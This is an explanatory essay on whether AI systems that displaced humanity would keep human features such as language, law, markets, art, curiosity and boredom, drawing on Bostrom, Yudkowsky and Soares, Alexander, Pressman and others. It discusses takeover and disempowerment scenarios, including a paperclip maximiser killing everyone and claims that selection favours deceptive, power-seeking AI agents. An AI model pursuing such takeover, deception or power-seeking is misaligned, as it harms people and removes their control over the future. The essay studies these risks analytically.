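# Would AI systems keep language, art, law and markets after displacing people?

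## What it would mean for AI systems to drop human features

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do a lot of work that only people used to do, and some researchers expect them eventually to do nearly all of it and make most decisions. If this went far enough, people would be displaced, meaning they would either have little influence or die out. A narrower question than whether displacement will happen is what the AIs' world would be like if it did. People talk, joke, make music, get bored, own things, sue one another and trade. AIs without people to deal with might keep doing most of this in some form, or hardly any of it.

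The blogger Scott Alexander described two extremes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). In his optimistic story, the AIs resemble smarter humans and have hopes that a person could recognise as hopes. They live alongside people for a while, and some people and machines merge. The machines and cyborgs then leave to colonise the galaxy, while ordinary humans mostly stay on Earth or die out. The robot civilisation has art, though humans could understand it no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. It also has science, philosophy, quarrelling political factions, and monuments to the great robots of the past.

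The pessimistic story is about a paperclip maximiser, a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. This is a stock example in writing on AI risk. The AI kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. It may run several centres, because signals take a long time to travel between stars, but every centre has the same goal and none is conscious. It studies the world only as far as this helps it make paperclips. It makes no art, builds no monuments, and erases the records of human history because it can use the atoms in them.

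In both stories, people lose control of the future and may be extinct. The stories differ in how much of the human way of life continues without them. Alexander expects the default outcome to fall between the two.

### Prediction and valuation

Arguments about AIs displacing people tend to mix predictions about how the AIs would behave with value judgments about whether the result would be good. Alexander starts with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, where Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life forms. Musk replied that yes, he was pro-human. Alexander at first thought the two men's values were irreconcilable, but then noticed that he could imagine some futures in which he would side with Page and others in which he would side with Musk. A good part of the quarrel is therefore about which future to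 expect.

Someone can be right about how rich a successor civilisation would be and still object to its killing people to take their place. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill humanity and take the Earth's resources, crewed by beings who are presumably as conscious and individual as people are. He bets that even Page would want to fight them off.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future without detailed inheritance from human morals would contain almost nothing of worth. This claim combines a forecast and a judgement. The forecast is that most possible minds would lack human boredom, so they would explore only as much as was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found. The judgement is that such a future would be worthless, even if the mind in charge had nearly every other human value. A reader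 can accept the forecast without sharing the judgement, or expect most human features to survive and still agree that losing a crucial one would make the future worthless.

Some sources that look like forecasts make no predictions. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described futures in which competition eliminates everything people value. He wrote that he was not claiming this would happen; he wanted to shake the confidence that evolution leads somewhere good. Other works give design advice. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) lists the institutions that an internet-wide society of AI agents (AI systems that take actions over many steps toward a goal) would need, but concedes that the list is a design specification and does not predict how agents will behave. The list therefore doesn't show that agents would have these institutions, since a society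 can need courts without getting them.

### The shedding view and the functional view

On the shedding view, advanced AIs would discard most distinctive human mental traits and social institutions. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this view using the example of curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Any capable mind has to investigate things it does not understand, and humans often do so because they feel curious. But a mind could instead estimate how useful a piece of information is likely to be and investigate when that justifies the effort. It could learn from past cases that a strange squawk in the bathroom is always worth checking, and that a discoloured patch of ground is worth checking only when doing so takes little effort. This calculation involves no delight, but it is a functional equivalent of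 curiosity, meaning a different mechanism that serves the same purpose.

Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI that began without curiosity would have no reason to add it, and that one that began with it might well replace it with a calculation of what information is worth seeking. They call this likely, not guaranteed. They also think an AI could have any number of quirks, though very probably not human ones, so they don't expect AIs to be cold logicians.

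On the functional view, many human features would persist or reappear, because large, complex societies need what those features do. The idea has roots in the sociologist Talcott Parsons's *Evolutionary Universals in Society* (1964), which defines an evolutionary universal as a development so important to further evolution that different systems are likely to hit on it under different conditions. His model case is vision, which evolved separately in molluscs, insects and vertebrates. His social examples include language, which every known human group has, and, for more complex societies, bureaucracy, money and markets, and a general legal system. He argued that a society can survive without one of these but cannot reach the higher levels of adaptive capacity.

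Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, apply this idea to AI. They argue that human societies rely on roles more than on individual virtue. A courtroom works because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. Software can fill a role too, and they expect large populations of AI agents to require digital equivalents of courtrooms, markets and bureaucracies. But Parsons drew his social cases from human societies, whose members cannot copy themselves or read one another's minds, so extending his idea to AIs requires an argument that he did not supply.

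The two views conflict less often than their names suggest, because Yudkowsky and Soares write mostly about what goes on inside a mind, and Evans and colleagues about arrangements between minds. Both views allow for a world of AIs that have no sense of humour but keep a commercial court busy. They also agree that functions such as enforcing promises must be performed somehow, but they disagree about how many ways there are to do it. If there are many ways for strangers to hold one another to their promises, there is little reason to expect AIs to choose the human one, but if only two or three work well, AIs will probably end up with something familiar.

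### Useful, inherited or incidental

Usefulness is only one reason a feature might survive, but it is the strongest reason when the feature would help achieve almost any goal. As Alexander points out, even the paperclip maximiser would study physics.

AIs might also keep a human feature through inheritance, meaning that they get it from their training data, their design or the institutions they enter, whether or not it is useful. Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, and the models pick up human ways of talking and arguing along with the facts. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for the magazine Quillette, the economist Robin Hanson calls AIs humanity's descendants and says they will hand on art, music, markets and law to the AIs they build. Institutions can also pass on features. An AI that joins a market where everyone writes contracts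 in English has to handle contracts in English, and if it stops, it loses every partner who still uses them. This is an example of a switching cost, which is what an AI loses by leaving a shared standard or institution that others still use.

Some traits are by-products, which exist only as side effects of other traits. Biologists call them "spandrels". Alexander thinks human music is probably one, and Yudkowsky and Soares allow that humour may be another. AIs could have by-products too. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that cares about memory-efficient code because that preference once helped with some other goal and training fixed it in place.

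These reasons are worth distinguishing because they lead to different predictions once conditions change. A useful feature should appear even in AIs that never encountered anything human, while a merely inherited one should not, and it may fade once the AIs no longer learn from people or deal with them. A by-product lasts as long as the traits that produce it, and an AI may not have those traits.

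Features that are useful now can also stop being useful. Some human display works as a costly signal, which is believable because those who lack the advertised quality cannot produce it. The peacock's tail is the textbook case, and some art may work the same way. AIs that can examine one another's code or internal states to check intentions and promises might not need such displays. Bostrom notes that professional lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits.

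### Four outcomes

"Survive" is too blunt a word for what might happen to a feature. Take language first. AIs might simply keep it. They would still have things to tell one another, and they would take over archives, manuals and contracts that people had written in words. (The obvious rival is latent communication, the exchange of a model's internal number vectors instead of words.)

Markets might keep their form and stop serving people. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with a business-running program. An algorithm-controlled fund buys the shares. Eventually there are no drivers left to sell to, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials to similar companies. Lending, trade and growth continue. Alexander doubts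 that an economy would easily reach this state, because the first companies have to sell to people, so every later company should serve people at least indirectly. It could still happen if a closed loop formed by accident, with one firm trading mining robots for steel and another trading steel for mining robots, or if small errors accumulated across a hundred layers of suppliers.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ordinary way that economies and states could stop serving people. Payments for labour make up around 60% of US output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. The economy serves people largely because firms need workers and workers spend what they earn. Once AI does the work, money by default stops going mainly to workers. Kulveit and colleagues see the same danger for governments, because a state funded by taxes on AI profits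 has little incentive to represent its citizens, whatever its constitution requires.

AI systems could replace law with something that serves the same purpose. Courts let strangers rely on each other's promises, mostly by penalizing people who break them. Bostrom speculates that advanced minds might instead commit themselves permanently and verifiably to an alliance, perhaps using mind-scanning to check the commitment and control over motivation to maintain it. Promises would then be at least as reliable as they are with courts.

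Art could disappear without being replaced. If human music is a by-product, it serves no function that another mechanism would need to take over, and a mind with a different design would lack it.

None of these pairings is fixed. Number vectors could replace words, and Alexander wonders whether self-running corporations might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect economic growth. Which outcome applies also depends on how broadly a feature is defined. Parsons observed that the eyes of molluscs, insects and vertebrates differ greatly in anatomy yet use the same chemistry. All of these animals have the same feature if it is defined as "an organ of sight", but the squid and the fly have only an equivalent if it is defined as "a vertebrate eye". A claim that AIs will "have law" is similarly unclear until someone specifies what would count as law.

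### One AI or many

Law and markets are arrangements between parties with different interests, so whether AI systems would keep them depends largely on how many such parties there are. A single dominant AI is one system, or many copies with the same goal, that faces no serious competitor. It would have nobody to sue or trade with, but it would still need science and a way for its distant parts to exchange messages. Bostrom's term "singleton" is broader and covers any world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, which could be a world government over many differing individuals.

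Counting the agents does not settle which case applies. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of a software team in which one AI agent plans, another executes and another reviews. These agents have different jobs, but all of them serve one project, and the team acts as a unit. Profit-seeking traders do form a society, even if every trader has the identical aim of making money, because each pursues its own profit. Copies of one model could therefore amount to a single dominant AI or to a crowd of rivals, depending on whether they all pursue the same paperclips or each pursues its own bank balance. Lee and colleagues also require autonomy, large scale and shared rules, and judge that no full AI society exists yet. (Since rules are part of their definition, it would be circular to cite the definition as evidence that AI societies will have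 law.)

Evans and colleagues think the picture of one giant mind is almost certainly wrong. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence, such as the one that came with language, grew out of new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. They add that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, produce something like a debate between several perspectives within a single chain of reasoning. This supports their case for institutions less than the history does, because a debate inside one model involves no rival owners or creditors, the parties that courts and prices exist to deal with. Alexander finds it far from obvious that many copies of GPT working together would resemble a nation more than a hive mind.

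Having many AIs would favour some human features and work against others. Competing AIs would need contracts and property more than a single dominant AI would. They would also be subject to selection, in which variants that copy themselves or gain resources faster come to make up more of a population. Selection works against anything that uses up resources and brings none in, whereas a single dominant AI that loved music could keep it for as long as it liked. The conditions that best preserve markets may therefore be bad for idle pleasures. Bostrom concluded that if competition did threaten such pleasures, only a singleton could protect them.

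### Why the question enters debates on catastrophic risk

People who argue about catastrophic risk from AI disagree about how likely humanity is to lose control and how much would be lost if it did. The size of the loss depends partly on what the AIs would keep. Displacement would look something like one generation succeeding another if Hanson is right that AIs will carry human culture forward, but nearly everything would be lost if the paperclip story is right.

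The survival of many human features would not necessarily make the outcome good. Kulveit and colleagues count the permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe even if the economy keeps growing, because people could no longer direct its resources to ends they had chosen. Bostrom describes an "uninhabited" society, more complex and capable than any today, that contains no conscious beings and therefore nobody whose welfare matters. His concern is that courts, prices and technical progress could all continue with no one there to benefit, not that the society would run on silicon. Neither the shedding view nor the functional view settles whether AIs would be conscious.

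Alexander would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not impose it by force. He also thinks someone will have to work to make the kind of AI he could comfortably leave the future to, because it will not appear by default.

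## Whether competition would remove human drives from minds

A drive here means an urge that moves a mind to act before it has worked out why the action is useful. Suppose nobody deliberately builds AIs with human drives, and the AIs compete for computers, energy and customers. Some would be curious, playful or easily bored, and others would not. The survival of the curious and playful ones would depend on whether their drives brought in at least as many resources as they used, and whether something else could do the same work with fewer.

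### Outsourcing the mind

Bostrom argues that competition could strip minds of human drives. In his scenario, someone scans a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program, called an upload. Uploads can copy themselves, so there are soon many of them. Researchers also learn to isolate a single ability in an uploaded mind, such as arithmetic, and connect it to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard connect more easily and therefore earn more, which gives the rest a reason to conform. There might be several standards, with some parts earning their income by translating between them.

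In a scenario Bostrom calls "The Mindless Outsourcers", mental modules become interchangeable, so an upload no longer needs to do its own arithmetic. It can buy time on a specialist module whenever it does its accounts, hire a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually hire an executive module to scan its goals and run its life. Some uploads would rather do all this themselves, and Bostrom compares them to people who grow their own vegetables or knit their own cardigans. They are less efficient, so the uploads that outsource crowd them out over time. The resulting society of modules hiring modules might contain nobody who is conscious. Curiosity would presumably disappear too, since an upload that can buy research by the hour does not need to want to know things.

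The argument is weakest in assuming that minds can be divided cleanly into separate modules, a problem Bostrom raises himself. A maths module might have to be tailored to the language module, and both to the executive module, before any of them worked well together. Standard parts would then be nearly useless, and the most efficient unit might be a bundle of abilities about the size of a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to count on this, since human-type minds may be the best design only for brains, which cannot copy their parts or send signals quickly to one another. He also compares the problem to the question in economics of why firms exist. A company could buy everything it needs from contractors, but it hires employees when finding, instructing and checking contractors would cost more than using them would save. Nobody knows what the equivalent costs would be for mental modules.

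In Bostrom's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay whole and may stay conscious, but they stop enjoying themselves. People like jokes, games, friendship and dancing because the dispositions behind them helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce, but those dispositions may not help in future. The minds that compete best might be those that do endless repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

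People have competed for a long time without losing their drives. Bostrom argues that this is because humans are currently out of balance with their surroundings. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would spend his time donating to sperm banks, but hardly any men do. People also have children slowly, and children take about 15 years to mature, so the economy has long been able to grow faster than the population, leaving people with income to spare.

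Uploads could reproduce by copying themselves, so their population could double within days. Economic growth could not keep up, and average income would fall until copies could barely afford to make more copies. At that point, a habit that wastes just 1% of a mind's income could be ruinous, though it would matter little in a rich population.

Bostrom sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition would lead to either scenario by default. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that human drives would survive than to be confident that they would disappear.

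### What a one per cent cost does

Bostrom gives no figures for how fast a trait that slows copying would disappear, but the rate is easy to calculate. Suppose half of a population of AIs spends a little time playing, and the playful ones make 99 copies for every 100 that the others make. The ratio of playful AIs to the rest starts at 1, and each generation multiplies it by 0.99. After *n* generations the ratio is 0.99ⁿ, and the playful share is 0.99ⁿ / (1 + 0.99ⁿ).

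After 100 generations the share falls from 50% to 27%. After 250 it is 7.5%, and after 500 it is about 0.7%. With human generations of 25 years, 500 generations would take 12,500 years. AIs that copied themselves once a day would complete 500 generations in less than a year and a half.

Minds with human drives could survive even as their share of the population falls. Bostrom notes that one kind of mind can outcompete another either by taking its resources until it dies out or by growing faster, so that the slower kind persists but controls an ever smaller fraction of the total. In the example, the playful AIs might grow by 2% a generation while the others grow by slightly more than 3%. After 500 generations there would be about 20,000 times as many playful AIs as at the start, but they would make up only 0.7% of the population. Bostrom counts this as a disaster too, because the others would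 have used up space and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. Human drives would still survive in this case, though he doubts that the minority could protect its property from its rivals indefinitely.

Everything so far assumes that play has no benefits. If playful AIs sometimes find better ways of working by chance, and these discoveries bring a gain of 1% a generation, the multiplier becomes 1 and the playful share stays at half. If the gain is 1.5%, the multiplier is 1.005, and after 500 generations the playful AIs make up 92% of the population. Whether competition removes a drive can therefore depend on whether a very small net effect is positive or negative, and nobody has measured that effect for AIs.

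The multiplier might also change as the trait becomes rarer. The AI researcher Beren (2026), in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, points out that many kinds of plankton coexist despite competing fiercely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes common because others gain by specialising against it. If play were an advantage only while fewer than a tenth of AIs did it (because the first few explorers found most of what was worth finding), the playful share would settle near 10%. This is a good argument against expecting uniformity, but it gives much less reason to expect any *particular* human trait to survive, since a population can be diverse without having that trait.

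AIs might also avoid the competitive disadvantage of play by postponing it. In the talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the strategy-stealing assumption, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that wants to build paperclips and an AI that wants happy people both need resources first. The second can copy every move the first makes and differ only in how it finally uses the resources it gains, so its values put it at no disadvantage. In the same way, a playful AI could work at full capacity for 500 generations and play afterwards.

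Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail. He worries mainly about what he calls "locust-like" values, which aim only at growing and consuming as fast as possible. A locust that reached a new galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip-maker would not do that, because it wants the galaxy for paperclips. Saving anything for later is a handicap when competing with a locust, and rivals can't bargain with it to prevent waste, because it wants the waste.

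A mind could also put off play more easily if play were a goal rather than a drive, because drives such as boredom and curiosity influence behaviour immediately. Bostrom notes that some pleasure-loving minds might survive only by permanently suppressing their inclinations, but a taste for play that never leads to play has barely survived.

### Exact copies and chosen copies

Competition could reduce playfulness even if AI systems copied themselves perfectly. Biological selection relies on copying errors to produce variation, but the population in the example was mixed to begin with, so the playful AIs would decline without any errors. If every AI were playful at the start, exact copying would keep it that way. But if one in a million were not, and the playful AIs had the same 1% disadvantage, the non-playful ones would make up half of the population after about 1,375 generations.

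Bostrom thinks advanced minds could probably prevent random errors, but not all other changes. Minds learn, pick up ideas from one another, add new abilities and recombine modules with unexpected results. Some uploaded people would also happily give up leisure to multiply. Preventing every such case might require a static society in which nobody could experiment.

Controlling which minds get copied would matter more than copying them accurately. Bostrom suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising minds that keep their enjoyments. In the example, a subsidy that offset the 1% loss each generation would bring the multiplier back to 1. But the scheme would have to cover every region, because a region that paid the subsidy would fall behind those that did not.

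People and companies now decide which AIs get copied, but writers disagree about whether this counts as control. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection operates on any systems that compete and vary, and that competition among companies and militaries will produce AI agents that deceive others and gain power. A Human Progress essay, *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, replies that AI development looks much more like the domestication of animals, because designers decide which systems "reproduce" and choose traits such as cooperativeness. *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the paper behind that essay, treats this distinction between blind and guided selection as the most important difference between biological and AI evolution. Darwin introduced natural selection by first describing how breeders select animals and plants.

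The comparison with domestication seems fair for as long as people choose which AIs to copy. A breeder who likes playful dogs can breed them even if playfulness would make a wolf less likely to survive. The comparison is less reassuring about a world in which AIs have displaced people, because people would no longer be making the choice. AIs might then choose which AIs to copy, but for their own reasons.

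### Doing the work of curiosity and boredom by calculation

The playful AIs in the example competed with AIs that had nothing in place of play. A drive is less likely to survive if rivals can get the same benefit using fewer resources. If play uses 1% of an AI's resources each generation and brings in 1.5%, while some calculation brings in the same 1.5% but uses only 0.2%, the playful share of the population falls from half to about 2% after 500 generations, even though play brings in more than it uses.

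Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent* that an AI could replace curiosity by calculating what information is worth, and boredom by calculating how long to keep trying new options before settling on the best one found. The second problem is called the exploration-exploitation trade-off. In the textbook version, a row of levers pay out different amounts, and there is too little time to pull them all.

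Suppose, for example, that an AI has ten pulls to divide between two levers. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other is untested, and is equally likely to give 0.9 every time or 0.1 every time. If the AI uses only the known lever, it gets 10 × 0.5 = 5.0. If it tries the untested lever first, half the time it gets 0.9, keeps pulling that lever, and ends with 9.0. The other half of the time it gets 0.1 and switches to the known lever for the remaining nine pulls, which gives a total of 0.1 + 4.5 = 4.6. Trying the untested lever first therefore gives an average of 6.8.

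The first pull of the untested lever yields 0.5 on average, the same as the known one. The whole gain of 1.8 comes from what the AI learns. That knowledge adds an average of 0.2 to each later pull, so there is no gain when only one pull is left. An AI that can do this calculation will investigate when doing so raises its expected return, even if it doesn't feel curious.

The AI can also use the sum to decide when to stop exploring. Once it has found a lever that yields 0.9, it loses 0.4 each time it goes back to the 0.5 lever. If it grew bored and switched back for three of its nine remaining pulls, it would lose 1.2. Yudkowsky and Soares give a larger example, in which an AI that wants only tasty cheesecake controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy trying every plausible recipe once. When further improvements became negligible, it would turn all the other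 galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that one kind until the end of time. The AI would know that a human would find this boring, but it would not care.

Telling such an AI how pleasant curiosity feels would not tempt it to become curious either. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to offering people a drug that makes them feel delighted whenever they open a car door. People already open car doors when they need to, so the delight would not improve their shopping trips, and it might make the trips worse if people interrupted them to keep opening and closing the door.

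This argument also applies to a single dominant AI with no competitors. Its resources are finite and it would rather use them for other things, so it has a reason to replace an inefficient urge. But that reason applies only if the AI treats curiosity as a means to something else. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that wants only titanium cubes and refuses to become a seeker of happiness because that would result in fewer cubes. By the same logic, an AI that started out valuing curiosity for its own sake would refuse to have it removed.

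The lever calculation is easy because someone has listed the possible payoffs in advance. Real exploration often has no such list, and estimating the value of something unknown takes time and computing power. Beren argues that human values are shortcuts for calculations too demanding for people to make. "Thou shalt not steal" replaces a long analysis of who might find out and what they would do. AIs with enough computing power could run that analysis every time. But computing costs money, and for AIs competing on thin margins, a quick urge that is right nine times out of ten can beat a slow calculation that is always right. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for something like this in a footnote, saying that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information.

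The levers' payouts also never change. If they shifted without warning, the AI would do best to retry old levers from time to time, and an observer might well describe it as restless. The cheesecake-eater can stop exploring because its tastes are stable and nobody threatens it. An AI with rivals can't safely stop, because the rivals keep inventing things. Competition may therefore discourage idle pleasures but encourage exploration.

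### The case that human drives would come back

Beren argues that competition produced human drives such as affection, play, curiosity and anger, so it would be odd if competition removed them. All four have analogues in other mammals. Animals with friends get help when in trouble. Play and curiosity lead a learning animal to try things it would otherwise never try. Anger discourages cheating. Beren concludes that AIs competing under similar conditions might evolve similar drives.

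Beren's conditions are demanding, however, and include roughly equal power, dealings that benefit both sides, memory of past behaviour and limited computing power. AIs might fail to meet several of them. If they could read one another's minds, cheating might become impossible, and the emotions that police it would no longer be needed. If they could compute the best moment to betray a partner, they might still cooperate indefinitely and have something recognisable as a civilisation, but Beren says they would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean.

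In the comments on *When does competition lead to recognisable values* at the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that evolution could have met the same needs in several ways. It might have produced sociable, tool-using omnivores whose instincts differed from human ones as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Another reader concedes that the drives could be built differently, but holds that they stabilise cooperation in any form. The two positions are compatible, since the need for exploration or loyalty might recur every time without ever taking its human form.

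John David Pressman (2025), in *Varieties of Doom*, goes further than Beren. Pressman, who has trained AI agents, thinks humans are born with a fairly small stock of built-in rewards and learn most of their behaviour because it helps them get what those rewards point to. He suspects this is true even of having children. Sex and bonding with a newborn are innate, but the general wish to reproduce may have come mostly from the advantages of a larger tribe. He says birth rates have been falling for 200 years because children have increasingly become an economic liability. If most human behaviour is useful in this way, we should expect other intelligent agents to arrive at any given behaviour too, unless there is a good reason to think otherwise.

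Pressman applies this to boredom. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so repeating a word makes the model more likely to repeat it again, and it can get stuck. An agent built on such a model needs something to break the loop. Pressman suggests that human boredom is largely a loop-breaker of this kind, working over several timescales, or else a mechanism that increases exploration when learning slows down. He expects any working agent to have a version of it. He also expects successful agents to keep seeking out things to learn, as several experimental ones already do, and he cites in support evidence that different models come to represent the world in similar ways.

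The inference from "useful to humans" to "useful to nearly any agent" is the weakest step. The birth-rate example is evidence against it. If people had children because children were useful, and stopped when they were not, then behaviour that was once useful can vanish within a few generations when circumstances change, and circumstances would change enormously for AIs. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims. It is usually applied to power, which helps with almost anything. Even for power, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough to show that AIs would disempower humanity. Play and a dislike of repetition are less obviously useful than power, so the presumption that AIs would have them needs at least as much argument.

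### Pressman's estimate

Pressman estimates how likely it is that AIs which replaced people would be beings a person could recognise as valuable, and he breaks the estimate into parts.

| Question about the AIs | Probability |
|---|---|
| Are they conscious? | 80% |
| Is there more than one of them? | 90% |
| Do they care about one another, given that they want to have fun? | 99% |
| Do they get bored? | 90% |
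| Do they avoid simply triggering their own reward signals? | 80% |
| Do they keep actively learning? | 90% |

These probabilities multiply to about 0.46, which Pressman lowers to about one in three because his list leaves things out. He also gives a 50% chance to a seventh property, the feeling of having a will of one's own, but does not think it essential and does not count it. He advises readers to take the figures "seriously but not literally".

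Only two of the six entries, boredom and active learning, are close to the drives discussed here. Their probabilities multiply to 0.81, so Pressman is considerably more confident that these drives would recur than the headline figure suggests. Most of the remaining doubt is about consciousness and whether AIs would cheat their own reward systems.

One commenter under the essay asks whether multiplying the probabilities like this requires the events to be independent. It does, and without independence, the same six figures mean the chance that all six properties hold could be as high as 0.80, if they tend to occur together, or as low as 0.29, if the failures never overlap. Independence also affects Pressman's other calculation, in which he multiplies the chances of failure and gets 0.0000004 for a future where nothing of value remains. A commenter notes that if there is only one AI, it cannot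 care about others, so the 1% Pressman uses for that failure should be 100%. This correction alone makes the result a hundred times larger.

Other readers dispute what the numbers measure. If losing any one property ruins the future, as Yudkowsky holds in *Value is Fragile*, then the relevant figure is the chance of losing at least one, which is 54% on Pressman's estimates. Another commenter points out that a paperclip maximiser could pass most of the test, because it could be self-aware, cooperate with its copies, avoid loops and keep learning. It would still make only paperclips, and Pressman would not want to call it a successor.

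The strongest objection to the default guess concerns by-products. A commenter accepts that much human behaviour is useful, but argues that a good deal of the rest is a side effect of useful behaviour. AIs will probably do the useful things by different mechanisms, which will have different side effects. Human curiosity evolved to find food and spot danger, but it also leads people to enjoy crosswords and ghost stories. An AI that calculated the value of information would find the food and spot the danger without wanting to know how a ghost story ends.

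### Whether an equivalent counts as keeping the drive

An outside observer could have trouble telling a curious AI from a calculating one. With ten pulls left, both try the untested lever, since what they learn can guide later pulls. On the last pull, the information has no later use. If pulling the untested lever then carries a fee of 0.01 and both levers have an expected payoff of 0.5, the calculating AI will decline, but a curious AI might pay the fee just to see what happens. A drive and its functional equivalent therefore lead to different behavior only where the drive is not useful.

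The functional view is right that investigation would continue. A society of AIs would still need some members to look into strange noises and test new materials, and they could decide when to do so by calculation, without feeling curious. But the shedding view is stronger on whether AIs would share anything of a human's inner life, except where they inherit curiosity as something they value for itself.

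Pressman shifts between these two standards in his estimate. He hopes for a future with conscious beings who have fun and care about one another, but he gives boredom a 90% chance because agents need to break out of loops, which is a claim about function. A mechanism that stops an AI from repeating a word would not stop it from eating the same cheesecake for a billion years. Pressman concedes that some versions of boredom would have no value, which is why he stops short of certainty. If boredom means tiring of a good thing because one has had it many times, the need to avoid loops supports a much lower number.

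It is less clear whether competition would remove the feelings that go with drives. Carlsmith thinks it is an open question whether any intelligent mind that can model itself and the world would be conscious, or whether intense competition could remove consciousness. He is more doubtful that pleasure would survive. If consciousness does come with self-modelling, an AI might have experiences while calculating the value of information, but the calculation does not require them to be enjoyable.

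## Whether art, music and humour would still serve a purpose

Art, music and jokes use up time and energy, so under competition their benefits would have to outweigh that use, as with play in the earlier calculation. The benefit of music is hard to see. Darwin found music puzzling for this reason, as Savage, Loui and colleagues (2021) recount in *Music as a coevolved system for social bonding*, and he guessed that it began as a way to charm the opposite sex. Researchers have since proposed several other benefits. AIs would need music only if they faced the problem it solves for people and couldn't solve it with less time and energy.

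### What people get out of art and music

Music may have no function. In 1997 the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake". People enjoy cheesecake because it concentrates the fat and sugar they evolved to like, and on Pinker's account they enjoy music because it stimulates abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as understanding speech and telling sounds apart. If Pinker is right, AIs with different abilities would have no reason to make music, and anything they made to stimulate their own abilities would resemble songs only by coincidence.

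Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of music in credible signaling*, give six reasons to doubt Pinker's account. Song-like calls evolved separately in birds, marine mammals, primates and insects. Music appears across human societies, it has a grammar-like structure, and newborn babies respond to it. Some people have specific musical deficits such as tone-deafness, and the oldest flutes are at least 40,000 years old. They admit that none of these points is enough alone, and several would also be true if music were a by-product. If music came from abilities that all humans share, all societies would have it and would have had it for a long time. Specific deficits prove little, since some people have trouble only with reading, and writing is too recent for humans to have evolved a special ability to read. The animal songs are better evidence, because they show that natural selection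 can favour something like music when it helps to win mates or defend territory.

Human music does not look much like a courtship display, however. Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues cite a large twin study that found no consistent link between musical ability and reproductive success. Children enjoy music long before puberty, and the sexes differ little in musical skill. If art did evolve to impress mates, AIs that reproduced by copying themselves would not need it for that, though they might still want to use it to show their ability to customers and allies.

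Savage and colleagues think musical ability evolved to strengthen social bonds. Other primates bond by grooming, but they groom one partner at a time, which takes too long in groups of more than about 20. Singing and dancing can include everyone at once. A steady beat and repeated patterns help people predict what comes next and keep in time. Succeeding feels good and makes them fonder of one another, even after the music stops. On this theory, people invented simple forms of music and then evolved greater musical ability, much as dairy farming led some populations to evolve the ability to digest milk as adults.

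Experiments find that people cooperate more after making music together than after doing something else. Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues reply that an effect need not be a function. Petting an animal calms people, for example, but petting did not evolve for that. They also ask what would prevent cheating. Someone immune to these warm feelings could benefit from everyone else's generosity and give nothing back, so the immunity should spread. This would be a worse problem for AIs, which might be able to edit out their own response to the music. They might also be able to make themselves loyal without music. The bonding theory therefore predicts music among AIs only if shared activity changes their attachments and they have no easier way to change them.

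Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues propose instead that music shows an audience how well a group already works together. Performing in time takes practice, so a polished performance suggests that the group has cooperated for a long time and would make a useful ally or a dangerous enemy. Magpie-larks seem to use duets this way. Pairs that have been together longer coordinate better, and resident males sing more in reply when a loudspeaker plays a well-coordinated duet in their territory. The evidence from people is weaker. In one experiment, listeners judged a group whose instruments were in time to be a better coalition than one whose instruments were consistently out of time, but not better than one whose timing was scrambled.

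The theory explains lullabies in a similar way. Singing shows a baby that it has a parent's attention, which siblings compete for.

Both kinds of signal assume that the audience has some reason to doubt the performer. Where interests coincide, as they do among the cells of a body, deception brings no benefit and signals evolve to use as few resources as possible. A single dominant AI would therefore have no use for such displays. Alexander suggests in *Should The Future Be Human?* that if art comes mostly from signalling, AIs that are less separate from one another than humans are might not have it. Rival coalitions of AIs would have more reason to display, but keeping in time would be a poor signal, because any two programs can do it perfectly by following a shared clock, even if they have never worked together.

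Researchers have not settled on one of these theories. Bowling, Hoeschele and Dunn (2021), in *Progress without exclusion in the search for an evolutionary basis of music*, consider signalling a strong contender but think its proponents were wrong to rule out the alternatives. Lumaca, Brattico and Baggio find the signalling argument convincing but say it still needs a model of how the signalling works.

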